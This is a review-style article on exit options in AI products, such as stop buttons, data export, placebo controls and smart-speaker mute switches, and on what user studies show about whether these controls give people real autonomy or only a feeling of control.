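# Exit Options in AI Products: Off Switches, Removal, Data Export, Local Models and Switching Providers

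## What an exit option is and how its effect is measured

An exit option is a feature that lets a person stop, switch off, remove, leave or replace a product with little effort or loss. The cancel button on an office printer is one example, since someone who has sent the wrong file can press it and lose only a few sheets. In AI products, exit options include the microphone switch on a smart speaker, the stop button beside a chatbot's reply, and the download page that lets a customer take stored data to a competitor. Designers and regulators recommend such features to keep users in charge and to make products trustworthy.

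Whether an exit supports user autonomy, meaning a person's ability to act on their own goals and choices, is an empirical question, and much depends on the product. An off button that suits a printer may not suit an agent, which is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal by acting on files, accounts or websites. A printer does nothing between jobs, but an agent may keep working while its user is elsewhere.

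Design researchers describe such features as affordances, meaning things an object or interface lets a person do. The perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, coined the noun for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In this sense, an affordance depends on both the object and its user. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. Exits also depend on the user. A command typed into a terminal lets a programmer halt a program but is no help to most other people.

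Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them. Donald Norman, who brought the word into design in 1988, cared mainly about whether people notice them. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) conceded that his earlier book had been about perceived affordances, the actions a user believes to be possible, and that designers had confused the two. *Affordances* (McGrenere and Ho, 2000) likewise found that Norman had changed Gibson's meaning and left his own ambiguous. On a screen, the actions that are possible can easily differ from those a user perceives, because a designer can draw a button that does nothing or leave a working function without any visible sign. Gaver's *Technology Affordances* called these false and hidden affordances and held that both lead to mistakes. An off switch that does nothing, called a placebo control, is a false affordance,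 while an opt-out buried three menus down is a hidden one. Norman wrote that affordances "are of little use if they are not visible to the users".

Visibility is also a matter of degree. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) uses a scheme in which an interface can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. A product can therefore allow users to leave and still discourage them, for example with a series of confirmation screens.

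### From "clearly marked exits" to guidelines for AI

The design rule "Provide clearly marked exits" goes back at least to *Improving a human-computer dialogue* (Molich and Nielsen, 1990), where it is one of nine principles. It means that users should be able to see a way out wherever they are, because people often choose a function by mistake and need an emergency exit without a long dialogue. Molich and Nielsen asked readers of the Danish *Computerworld* to find the faults in a fictional telephone index for a text terminal, and sorted 30 faults under the nine principles. The fault listed under this rule was that the first prompt might offer no way out. The 77 entrants, most from industry, found 37 percent of the faults on average.

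At first the principle was only the opinion of two teachers. In *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that he and Molich drew up their initial list in 1989 to grade student exercises. For the 1994 version, he collected 249 usability problems from 11 development projects and 101 published usability principles, and scored how well each principle explained each problem. He then ran a factor analysis, which groups variables that vary together, on the resulting 25,149 data points. The new list included exits under the heading "user control and freedom", and Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* still refers to a clearly marked "emergency exit".

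That analysis is evidence that the principle helps to explain faults in real software, but it does not show whether people with an exit act more freely than people without one. The principle can also be hard to apply. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) reported that evaluators had more difficulty with the heuristics about exits and user errors than with the others, so a product may well pass an expert review with an exit missing.

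*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), written by a team based largely at Microsoft, applied the idea to AI. It condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines, and three of them each restate part of the exit rule. Users should be able to easily dismiss or ignore AI services they do not want, easily correct the system when it is wrong, and use global controls to set what it monitors and how it behaves. Microsoft repeats the wording of the first in its toolkit for designers. Forty-nine practitioners then looked for examples in 20 popular products and reported 313 applications and 277 violations of the guidelines. Global controls were found to be relevant but not widely implemented. For example, one tester searched the settings of an autocomplete function and found nothing to change.

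The evaluators were usability professionals who inspected interfaces for about an hour each, so the study describes which controls products offer but provides little evidence of what users gain from them. None of the 18 guidelines concerns the larger exits of uninstalling a product or moving to another provider.

Hannah Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the 1990 rule to chatbots and agents. Cohoon uses it to explain why they need a stop button, a way to fork a conversation, and version control, which keeps earlier states of a piece of code so that a user can return to them. This is design advice, and Cohoon reports no test of it. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to the telephone index, where leaving the prompt ended everything the program was doing. Closing an agent's window may leave a job running on the provider's server,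 and stopping the job does not recall an email it has already sent.

### What an exit ends

It therefore helps to sort exits by what they end, and to ask what may continue after each one.

| What ends | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor's capture | A microphone switch | Recordings from before |
| A running action | A stop button on a chatbot or agent | Completed steps, and jobs the agent started elsewhere |
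| A feature | A setting that turns off AI summaries in an email program | The rest of the product, including its data collection |
| The installed product | Uninstalling an app | The account, stored data and earlier permissions |
| The relationship with the provider | Closing the account and taking the data to a competitor | Copies the provider keeps, and the user's own habits |

Users can easily mistake one exit option for another. A person who deletes an app may believe that this also ends its access to their calendar, but that takes a separate step called revocation, which means withdrawing a permission or credential given earlier. Ending the relationship with a provider often has the highest switching cost, meaning the money, time, data or habits a person loses by changing. Data portability, the ability to obtain one's data in a reusable form and take it elsewhere, lowers that cost. A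 local model runs on the user's own device, so it does not depend on the provider's servers.

### Why an exit might make a product more trustworthy

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a product. Trustworthiness is whether the product and the company behind it will do what the user relies on them to do. Either can change without the other. For example, an off switch that does nothing can raise users' trust in a device that keeps recording, while a reliable off switch that no customer has heard of makes the device more trustworthy without changing users' trust.

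Ibrahim and colleagues review several ways in which interfaces raise users' trust without making the product more trustworthy. Humanlike cues foster trust that can help conceal data collection, and people think an AI system is more capable when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. Amershi and colleagues dropped "build trust" from their candidate guidelines because it was too vague to design for directly. The better argument for exit options is that they might make a product more trustworthy by limiting harm, disciplining the provider, or letting the user check a claim.

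How much harm an exit prevents depends on timing. Suppose an assistant sends four wrong invoices a minute, the user notices after five minutes, and the stop takes effect a minute later. By then twenty-four invoices have gone out. An instantaneous stop would have prevented only the last four, and the user would have had to notice sooner to prevent any of the others. If the assistant's first step is irreversible, stopping it afterward does not undo that step.

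The idea that customers can push a provider to improve by leaving comes from economics. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline. Members or customers can exit, as parents do when they move a child to another school, or they can stay and use voice, by complaining, organising or voting. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and speak up even when they could leave. For a chatbot, cancelling the subscription is exit, and a bug report or a public petition is voice.

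The option to leave gives people influence only under certain conditions. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, 2017) formalises these conditions using a government that takes something from a citizen. The government gives it back only if it values keeping the citizen more than what it took, and if the citizen would lose less by leaving than what was taken is worth to them. A single chatbot subscriber will rarely meet the first condition, but a large business customer might, as might many subscribers leaving at once. Making it easier to switch providers helps with the second. A cancellation by itself also doesn't show the company what went wrong.

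Exit options can also let users test a provider's claims. If a company advertises that its assistant runs entirely on the user's device, a customer can check by turning off the network connection and asking it a question. A switch that visibly cuts a microphone's circuit lets users confirm with their own senses that it is off, which researchers call perceptible assurance. Such tests are reliable only to the extent that they don't depend on the provider. For example, an indicator light controlled by software may not show whether the microphone is really off.

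A common objection is that exits make users responsible for safety, since users must find, understand and remember to use each control, and are blamed if they don't. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a study that gives this objection some support. ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chats out of model training had to either give up their chat history or find an opt-out request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the participants found the request, but the company could still say that it offered an opt-out.

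Defenders of exits can answer that the problem there was the hiding and the penalty. A visible switch takes seconds to use, and removing it would help nobody. This seems right for a single switch but weaker for a household with dozens of products, each with its own settings. Such a household would have to rely mostly on safe defaults and use exits for the problems those defaults miss. Molich and Nielsen took a similar view of errors in 1990, when they ranked designs that prevent a problem above even good error messages.

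Hirschman's own theory suggests a different objection. He thought that exit weakens voice, because dissatisfied people who leave no longer press for change from within. If the most demanding parents leave a public school, its officials may welcome the drop in complaints. A chatbot company could likewise lose the customers who would have protested against a bad change. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an essay written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, adds that leaders respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, because people with no way out organise, but respond less in between. On that account, a chatbot company that lets customers leave but keeps their history could be the least responsive, and making it slightly easier to switch might not help.

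One reply to the argument for closed exits is that leaving and complaining are separate decisions, as the political theorist Brian Barry pointed out, so a person may do both or neither. Another comes from the model of Clark, Golder and Golder, in which voice has influence only when the speaker could credibly leave. The argument also relies on cases such as a dictator raising the price of water, which nobody can do without, and few chatbot users are in that position. The worry about lost voice therefore looks weaker for consumer AI than for schools, although it would grow if an assistant became as hard to do without as a bank account.

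### Four kinds of evidence

Claims that an exit supports autonomy are based on measurements of quite different things. The easiest to measure is perceived control, which is how much control people report having, usually on a questionnaire. Perceived control may well affect whether someone is comfortable with a product or keeps using it. However, it cannot show that the control exists, because a convincing placebo switch could produce the same answers as a working one.

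Actual use of the option is harder to fake. Norman complained that designers argued about what people "really" want with very little data, and he advised watching people in their normal surroundings: "Don't speculate. Don't argue. Observe." If people press the button, they have at least found it and thought it worth pressing. Low use is ambiguous. An opt-out that nobody selects may be unwanted, unknown or impossible to find, and an option that is rarely used may still be worth having, as a fire door is. A usage rate becomes informative once a study also records how many people knew of the option, how many tried it and how many succeeded. For example, a count of ChatGPT opt-outs alone could not have distinguished users who were content from those who could not find the opt-out.

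Measuring changes in behaviour or outcomes comes closer to what an exit is for. Researchers can check whether recording stopped, how many further actions an agent took after a stop command, or whether customers who could export their data went on to switch. For agents, this evidence shows whether the exit works at all, and engineers can gather some of it without asking users anything. Measuring effects on people requires a comparison, because those who turn a feature off probably differed beforehand from those who leave it on. A study therefore has to assign the option at random or find another way to separate its effect from those differences. A good outcome may also come with a loss of autonomy, as when a lock that an employer imposes on a worker's phone cuts screen time against the worker's wishes.

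The remaining kind of evidence comes from scales based on self-determination theory, which measure autonomy more directly. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed the theory, treat autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, alongside competence and relatedness. They define it as the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's own values, which is compatible with depending on others. On instruments such as the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, people rate how far they agree with statements about having choice and freedom in what they do, or about feeling obliged to do it. Researchers call such a scale validated when they have checked that its items measure one thing consistently and relate to other measures as the theory predicts. A validated scale has an advantage over a question written for a single product study because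 researchers can use it to distinguish a sense of acting willingly from satisfaction with an interface, and can compare results across studies.

A questionnaire about life in general is probably too coarse to detect the effect of one switch on one device, so a product study needs items about the product itself. Even well-chosen items measure only what the user experiences, but user autonomy also includes whether the user's choices take effect. Someone who presses stop, sees the word "stopped" and closes the laptop will give the same answers whether or not the agent is still running.

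## Experiments on controls that do little or nothing

Placebo controls are common outside software. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York City deactivated its crosswalk buttons long ago, and that the thermostat on an office wall is probably a dummy that keeps staff from calling the landlord. Researchers have studied similar controls in software, along with controls that work but give users very little power. These experiments are relevant to exit options because they show how much people's ratings and behaviour can change without any change in their actual power.

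### A slider that shuffles the feed

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested placebo settings for social media in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), which paired an interview study with an online one. Participants browsed a feed with a slider for the popularity of the posts. The working version filtered posts by popularity, while the placebo version put them in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no setting. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves or found reasons why the posts did fit the setting.

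Several members of the same team later found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. The researchers randomly gave each person no setting, a working slider, a placebo slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Having a setting raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, with a 96 percent probability that the increase was below 0.45. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users reading their own feeds also found little difference.

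The gap may exist because the 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time. Anyone who ignored the slider saw only those ten, so even a random slider was useful for bringing up new posts. In 2025, participants could scroll to see more. The original placebo may therefore have given people something they wanted, even though it didn't do what its label said.

Hsu and colleagues also tested four explanations for why a placebo might please people: the user's expectations, the act of clicking, the variety of a shuffled feed, and knowing that a control is available. The results favoured expectations. Only people who used a slider were more satisfied, and the difference was slight. Using the placebo raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent, but only 28 percent of those who had it used it.

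For exit options, the most relevant of these explanations is knowing that a control is available, since people rarely use most exits. The evidence for it is mixed. In the main experiment, an unused slider showed no sign of making people feel more in control. Among the Twitter users, it did seem to make people feel more in control, but not more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people read the statement "I felt in control" in two ways. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. A questionnaire about an off switch would have the same ambiguity.

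Other research suggests that giving users a control does not automatically improve their ratings. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) found that letting users appeal content moderation decisions did not make them see the system as fairer or more trustworthy. *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026) showed all participants the same posts but offered only half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. However, participants who chose filtering rated the posts as more hostile than similar participants who had no choice, perhaps because choosing the filter had raised their expectations.

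A larger body of evidence casts doubt on the psychology behind the placebo effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Earlier research had suggested that people feel luckier when they pick their own lottery ticket, even if every ticket has the same chance of winning. In the new experiments, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. A placebo effect on satisfaction is still possible, because people can enjoy a pointless choice without overestimating what it does.

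A control that does nothing therefore probably raises satisfaction less than the 2018 result suggested. But in the 2025 experiment, people who used the placebo slider felt about as much in control as people who used the working one, so no one could have told from their ratings which slider worked.

### The control paradox in privacy

A control that works can also mislead people if it covers only part of a risk. For *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein ran three experiments with university students to test their suspicion that people who control the release of information pay less attention to who sees it and how it is used.

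In the first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a campus networking site that was supposedly about to launch. Half of them read that the site would publish their profile. The others read that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which gave them less control over publication but also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. They nevertheless answered only 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent among those told their profiles would be published.

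In the second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers also varied the audience. When publication was random, students held back more if both faculty and other students could read the site than if only students could. When publication was certain, adding faculty made less difference. This fits the idea that control over release distracts people from who will read what they disclose, but the evidence is fairly weak because the interaction between the two factors was only just statistically significant.

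The third experiment gave 134 students more control rather than less. They answered ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, and the researchers planned to publish the results. In one group, answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box to give permission, either one box for all ten answers or one for each. All the students could already keep an answer private by skipping the question, but those with boxes released more, and those with a box for each question released the most. Everyone with a single box ticked it. One group could also release their gender, age and country of birth, which make a person much easier to identify, and every member agreed to publish all three.

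Brandimarte and colleagues describe a "control paradox" in which people who feel in control of their information may share so much that they end up more exposed. They compare it to evidence that drivers who wear seat belts drive more recklessly.

Parts of the result have other possible explanations. The random draw made publication uncertain as well as less controllable, and some students may have disliked the uncertainty. Others may have made less effort for a profile that few people might read, although the two groups wrote about equally long answers to the open questions. The third experiment avoids both problems because it had no random draw. It still doesn't show that anyone shared too much, and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for that. Their evidence of a mistake is that students responded to a tick box but not to the risk of being identified.

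The boxes gave students real control, since the researchers promised to publish only what students approved. But if a chatbot company added a similar setting and users shared more, the company could not tell from the increase whether users were making a better-informed choice or had overestimated what the setting covered.

### A small say in a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked how much influence people need over an algorithm before they will use it. They had earlier found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

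Participants predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory experiment | Chose the model, online experiment |
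|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants, including an additional group who saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. The online experiment had 816. An adjustment of up to 2 percentiles can do little to correct a bad forecast, because it is only about a ninth of the model's average error. Yet almost as many people chose to use the model with this adjustment as with one five times as large. Those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.33 on average.

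A third experiment measured the satisfaction of 818 people after they made ten forecasts by an assigned method. Participants who could adjust the model's output were more satisfied than those who had to accept it, and those limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. Participants who could make adjustments also thought more highly of the model. For the next ten forecasts, 30 percent of them chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12 percent of those who had been unable to adjust it.

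Here, a control that let people change very little helped them reach their own goal, because the model was more accurate than they were. Those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses in the first two experiments. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same control would have led them to make worse forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar increase when the forecasts came from another participant, who was not an expert. The share who accepted that person's forecasts rose from 21 to 41 percent when they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles.

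Participants in the first two experiments also had an exit: they could decline to use the model. In the online experiment, 53 percent declined when they couldn't change the model's forecasts, but only 32 percent did when they could change each forecast by 2 percentiles. A company could likewise add a token control to keep customers from leaving, then cite the higher usage as a sign of trust.

The main effect has held up in a recent replication. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and again more of them chose the model when they could adjust it. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect. Even the limited adjustment let people change a prediction by up to 50 bicycles, which is substantial for a model with an average error of 80. The replication therefore supports the value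 of adjustment in general but does not test whether a token amount is enough.

### Chatbots and leaving

The three original papers predate current AI assistants, and their participants used a news feed, a survey and a statistical model. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) is a closer test, in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit the transcript afterwards, a second could edit it freely, and a third could also see suggestions from a language model, which flagged identifying details and proposed replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The suggestions significantly reduced how much identifying information people disclosed. Free editing sometimes increased it, because people elaborated and added new details.

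All three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, including the one with no editing. The suggestions protected people without making them feel more in control, which is the reverse of a placebo. If Li and colleagues had relied on the questionnaire alone, they would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, describes a possible case of the control paradox in everyday use. Some participants protected their privacy by using temporary chats or a service that required no account. The study concludes that they still had limited control, because companies have broad access to conversations that users may assume are private. It would take a randomised comparison, rather than accounts like these, to show whether a temporary mode leads people to disclose more.

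It is less clear how the results apply to leaving a product. A slider changes something the user keeps looking at, and 60 seconds is long enough to rate a feed. Someone who closes an account may benefit only months later, when they no longer answer the company's surveys. Users can also check some exits more easily than others. A deleted app disappears from the screen, but a request to erase stored data may produce no visible result, so a placebo would be harder to detect.

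Defaults make low use of an exit even harder to interpret. The randomised trial *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* tested working controls for sensitive content and found that defaults influenced what people chose. When later invited to review their settings, participants whom a default had steered away from the reduced-sensitivity option switched no more often than others.

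### When feeling in control is worth having

Defenders of placebo buttons reply that feeling in control is good for people even when the feeling is false. Klusowski and colleagues trace this view to psychologists who proposed that an illusion of control has psychological and physiological benefits. Their own results suggest that the illusion is rarer than those psychologists assumed, but do not show that the feeling is worthless when it occurs. The participants who enjoyed forecasting more when they could adjust the model got some benefit from being able to do so.

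How much a false feeling of control matters depends on what it leads people to do. A pedestrian who presses a dead crosswalk button usually loses nothing, because the lights change on a timer anyway. False confidence about privacy does more harm. Hsu and colleagues cite Facebook, which promised users they could restrict data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with apps those friends used. The practice led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. Users who trusted the setting had a reason to post things they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

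Consent matters too. Some patients benefit from a placebo even when their doctor has told them it is one, and a player may not mind that a power-up in a game does nothing. Hsu and colleagues allow for rare cases where a user would endorse being deceived, such as when a platform ignores requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. Few people would endorse a fake stop button on an agent, since a user who believes the agent has stopped has no reason to look for another way to stop it.

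## Microphone switches on smart speakers

Owners of a smart speaker can't tell by looking whether its mute button really turns off the microphones, because either way a light turns red and the speaker stops answering. This matters because the microphones otherwise stay on all day, often in a bedroom or living room, and the manufacturer may benefit from collecting data. Researchers have studied whether people use mute buttons and what would convince them that the buttons work.

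### How a speaker listens, and three ways to silence it

A smart speaker runs a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that answers spoken requests. Its microphones stay on so that it can respond to a wake word, and the device itself compares incoming sound with that word's acoustic pattern. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker does not store audio or send it to the company's servers until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button to start the assistant. A blue light then comes on and the speaker streams the request to Amazon, including a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word.

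This filter makes mistakes. In 2018, an Alexa device in Portland mistook a family's private conversation for a series of commands and sent a recording to one of their contacts (Ahmad, Akter and colleagues, *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, 2022). Amazon's Follow Up Mode also lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, a newer version of the assistant.

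An owner who wants the speaker to stop listening may have three options.

| Way of silencing | What it does | What the owner can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software mute | Tells the device's program to stop using the microphone | The speaker no longer answers | Software can reverse it |
| Switch that cuts the circuit | Removes power from the microphone | The speaker no longer answers, and the app cannot unmute it | The cut is hidden inside the case |
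| Pulling the plug | Removes power from the whole speaker | The cord is out and the lights are off | The speaker does nothing until it restarts |

A voice device from Home Assistant, a home automation project, has both an on-screen mute control and a physical mute switch. The on-screen control does not work while the physical switch is set to mute. An owner can test this in a few seconds, but the test shows only that the switch overrides the app, not that the microphone has lost power. Getting no reply to the wake word is even weaker evidence that the microphone is off, because a program could ignore the wake word and keep recording.

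Amazon states that the button on its Echo speakers disconnects power to the microphones and turns on a red light. Hackaday's *Is Your Echo Flex Listening?* (2021) describes how an investigator known as Electronupdate opened one Echo model and exposed the circuitry inside its chips, because the markings on the parts were confusing. The red light came on when the microphone had no power, so the button appeared to work as Amazon states. This is good evidence about one model, but few owners could repeat the test on their own speaker. Unplugging the speaker is the only one of the three options that almost anyone can verify, provided the speaker has no battery.

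### Whether owners use the button

*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) found that only two of 17 smart speaker owners had used the mute button. The owners kept a diary for a week in 2017 and were then interviewed at home. Eleven knew about the button, three more knew it existed but not how it worked, and three didn't know about it. Of the two who had used it, the one who used it more did so to stop a child from playing with the speaker.

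When asked how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine owners thought of unplugging it before they thought of the mute button. One said unplugging felt safer "because I understand how electricity works". Four said that having to press a button would defeat the purpose of a hands-free device. A few wrongly believed they could mute the speaker by voice. Even if they could, they would not be able to unmute it by voice, because its microphone would be off.

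Lack of awareness explains only part of this low use, because nine of the eleven owners who knew about the button did not use it. Many owners had few privacy concerns. The people with stronger concerns were mostly non-owners, eight of whom had refused to buy a speaker partly because of those concerns. A count of button presses among owners would not include them.

Mute buttons can also be inconvenient. For *Blackout and Obfuscator* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues visited 24 households and let people try the built-in mute button and two add-ons with remote controls. One add-on cut power at the wall outlet. The other emitted ultrasound, which people cannot hear but which drowns out speech at the microphone. All participants found the built-in button the least convenient because they had to walk to it. They disliked waiting for the speaker to restart after a power cut, and some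 objected to owning another remote control. But they trusted the add-ons more than the button, partly because the speaker's manufacturer had not made them. The researchers gathered these reactions in a single visit, after asking about privacy, so the study does not show which device people would use for months.

Muting and unplugging seem to be more familiar habits in Saudi Arabia. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 16 owners in Riyadh and Jeddah a packet of diaries, home maps and imagined scenarios, then interviewed them in August and September 2024. Several said they muted the speaker, one of them whenever she was not using it. Many unplugged it or turned it off at sensitive times, some because they did not trust the mute button. Some kept the speaker in a bedroom to limit who could use it, and one turned it off whenever someone entered the room.

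Alorini and colleagues do not count how many of their Saudi participants muted or how often, and the participants had spent days answering prompts about privacy before their interviews. The study therefore does not show that Saudi owners mute more often than American ones. The interviews do suggest concern for guests as a motive, which was less prominent in the American study. One man recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable near a device with a camera. Only three of the 16 participants were women, so the study provides less evidence about how women themselves handle such situations.

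Both studies also rely on what people remember and choose to report. Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues (2019) proposed a more direct measure in *Making Privacy Graspable*. They wired an Echo Dot to a small computer that could log every use of the mute function, and planned to give such speakers to new users for four weeks. For the last two weeks, users would also have a "Privacy Hat", an object that mutes the speaker when placed on top. The paper presents the plan and a focus group of four people, one of whom regularly muted the speaker before going to bed. Such logs would show whether a more visible control changes what people do, which interviews cannot establish.

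### Do people trust a physical switch more?

Ahmad and colleagues tested microphone controls with 261 voice assistant users in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw one of six virtual prototypes and imagined having a private conversation with a friend in a hotel room with the device present. The microphone control was either a sliding switch on the device or a button in a phone app. Participants could tell whether the microphone was off from a colored light, from a message in the app, or by looking through a transparent cover to see whether a plug had come out of its socket.

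Compared with the app, the physical switch raised trust by 0.41 points and perceived control by 0.51 points, on scales built from five-point ratings. It also raised usability by 10.7 points out of 100. The type of feedback (a light, a message or the sight of the plug coming out of its socket) had no significant overall effect on any of the three measures.

The physical switch was on the speaker and the software button was on a phone, so the comparison mixed the type of control with its location. Some participants complained about having to use the phone, and others wanted the speaker to confirm that it was muted. A software button on the speaker might therefore have narrowed the gap. More importantly, participants were judging pictures, in which a switch that didn't disconnect the microphone would have looked the same. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that people assume a physical switch disconnects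 the microphone, which leaves manufacturers responsible for making sure it does.

Ahmad and colleagues also see signs of the control paradox that Brandimarte and colleagues described, because participants who felt more in control rated the risk as lower. They warn that owners with a reliable switch might become careless and leave the speaker unmuted during sensitive conversations. A correlation between two ratings is weak evidence for that prediction. If the switch works, people who feel safer after using it are right. The worry applies mainly to people who feel safer because the switch exists and then forget to use it.

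### Candid Mic, a microphone with a visible power cut

Do, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Powering for Privacy*, set out to build a microphone that users could check by looking at it. They first interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy, and showed them mock-ups of microphones powered by the heat of a finger, by rubbing, or by light that entered when the user opened a cover. The team chose the cover design after participants worried that a coffee cup might set off the heat-powered version and some thought rubbing took too much effort.

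The resulting prototype, Candid Mic, is a small hinged case with no battery. Light-sensitive cells in the base supply the power, the microphone sits in the lid, and the wires between them run through the hinge. Opening the case exposes the cells to light and joins the wires. Closing it cuts the power in two ways, by blocking the light and by separating the wires, and the user can see the gap between them. A patch of color-changing material is green when it has power and magenta when it does not. The microphone needs little energy because it sends sound by altering a radio signal from a nearby transmitter, which takes far less power than producing its own.

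Sixteen people with privacy concerns about smart speakers tried both Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, in an order that varied between participants. For each device, they watched a video about how it worked, asked about the weather, tested the mute function and rated their confidence in two statements.

| Statement | Median, Candid Mic | Median, Echo Dot | Participants' ratings of Candid Mic relative to the Echo Dot |
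|---|---|---|---|
| When muted, the microphone cannot hear me | 5 | 2.5 | 14 higher, 1 equal, 1 lower |
| When unmuted, the microphone can hear me | 4.5 | 5 | 10 equal, 6 lower |

Candid Mic made people much more confident that a muted microphone was off, and slightly less confident that an unmuted one would pick up their commands. Both differences were statistically significant. In interviews, many participants, including some who knew little about electronics, said they trusted the device because they could see the break in the circuit.

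The Echo Dot was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Participants could see Candid Mic's wires separate, but the researchers never told them that Echo devices also have an internal cut-off, so some of the gap may reflect this missing information. The sample also included many people with a background in computer science, and everyone in it already had privacy concerns.

The test also used a simulation because the real prototype worked only in a very precise position. A researcher behind a one-way mirror watched each participant, captured their commands with a hidden microphone and passed them to the Alexa app. A concealed coin battery powered the color indicator. Participants were confident that a closed case could not pick up their speech, but the room contained a microphone they did not know about. They may have been right about the case, but seeing that one microphone has no power does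 not rule out a second one.

One participant said the disconnected wires could be a deception, and another wondered whether the indicator ran on a separate circuit. The second suspicion was reasonable even for the working prototype, whose indicator and microphone draw power from different light-sensitive cells in the same case. For people who distrust the manufacturer, Do and colleagues propose selling speakers without microphones so that customers can buy a microphone from another company.

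The results are hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that a visible disconnection added no trust. One possible reason is that people could handle Candid Mic and watch the wires separate, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' online participants saw only a virtual prototype. Another is that Candid Mic differed from the Echo Dot in many ways, including its shape, its power source and the explanation that came with it. Ahmad and colleagues varied the control and the feedback separately, so their study better isolates the effect of a visible cut, though with a less realistic device. For now, the evidence for physical controls is firmer than the evidence for visible wiring. A stronger test would give people the same working switch with and without a window onto the circuit.

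### Three principles for a switch that people can check

Several of the same researchers later drew general rules from this work. In *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out three principles for sensors that people own:

- **Direct physical manipulation:** the user turns the sensor on or off through an action that makes sense in everyday life, such as covering a lens.
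- **Perceptible assurance:** the user can notice the sensor's state, and the design physically guarantees that the indicator is correct, for example by running the indicator and the sensor on the same power.
- **Activation that matches intent:** the sensor turns on only when the user deliberately acts, and turns off automatically when the user has finished.

Tape over a laptop camera satisfies the first two principles. Anyone can see that it blocks the view, and no remote attacker can remove it, whereas attackers have found ways to use a webcam without turning on its indicator light. Tape fails the third principle because people forget to put it back after a call. The Smart Webcam Cover, an earlier prototype from the same group, addresses this with a film over the lens that is opaque unless current flows through it. The user presses a button to make the film clear, and it turns opaque again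 when a sensor detects that the camera's indicator light has gone out. An attacker who suppresses the light would therefore record only the opaque film. In a test with 20 people who already used webcam covers, participants trusted this one more than a manual cover.

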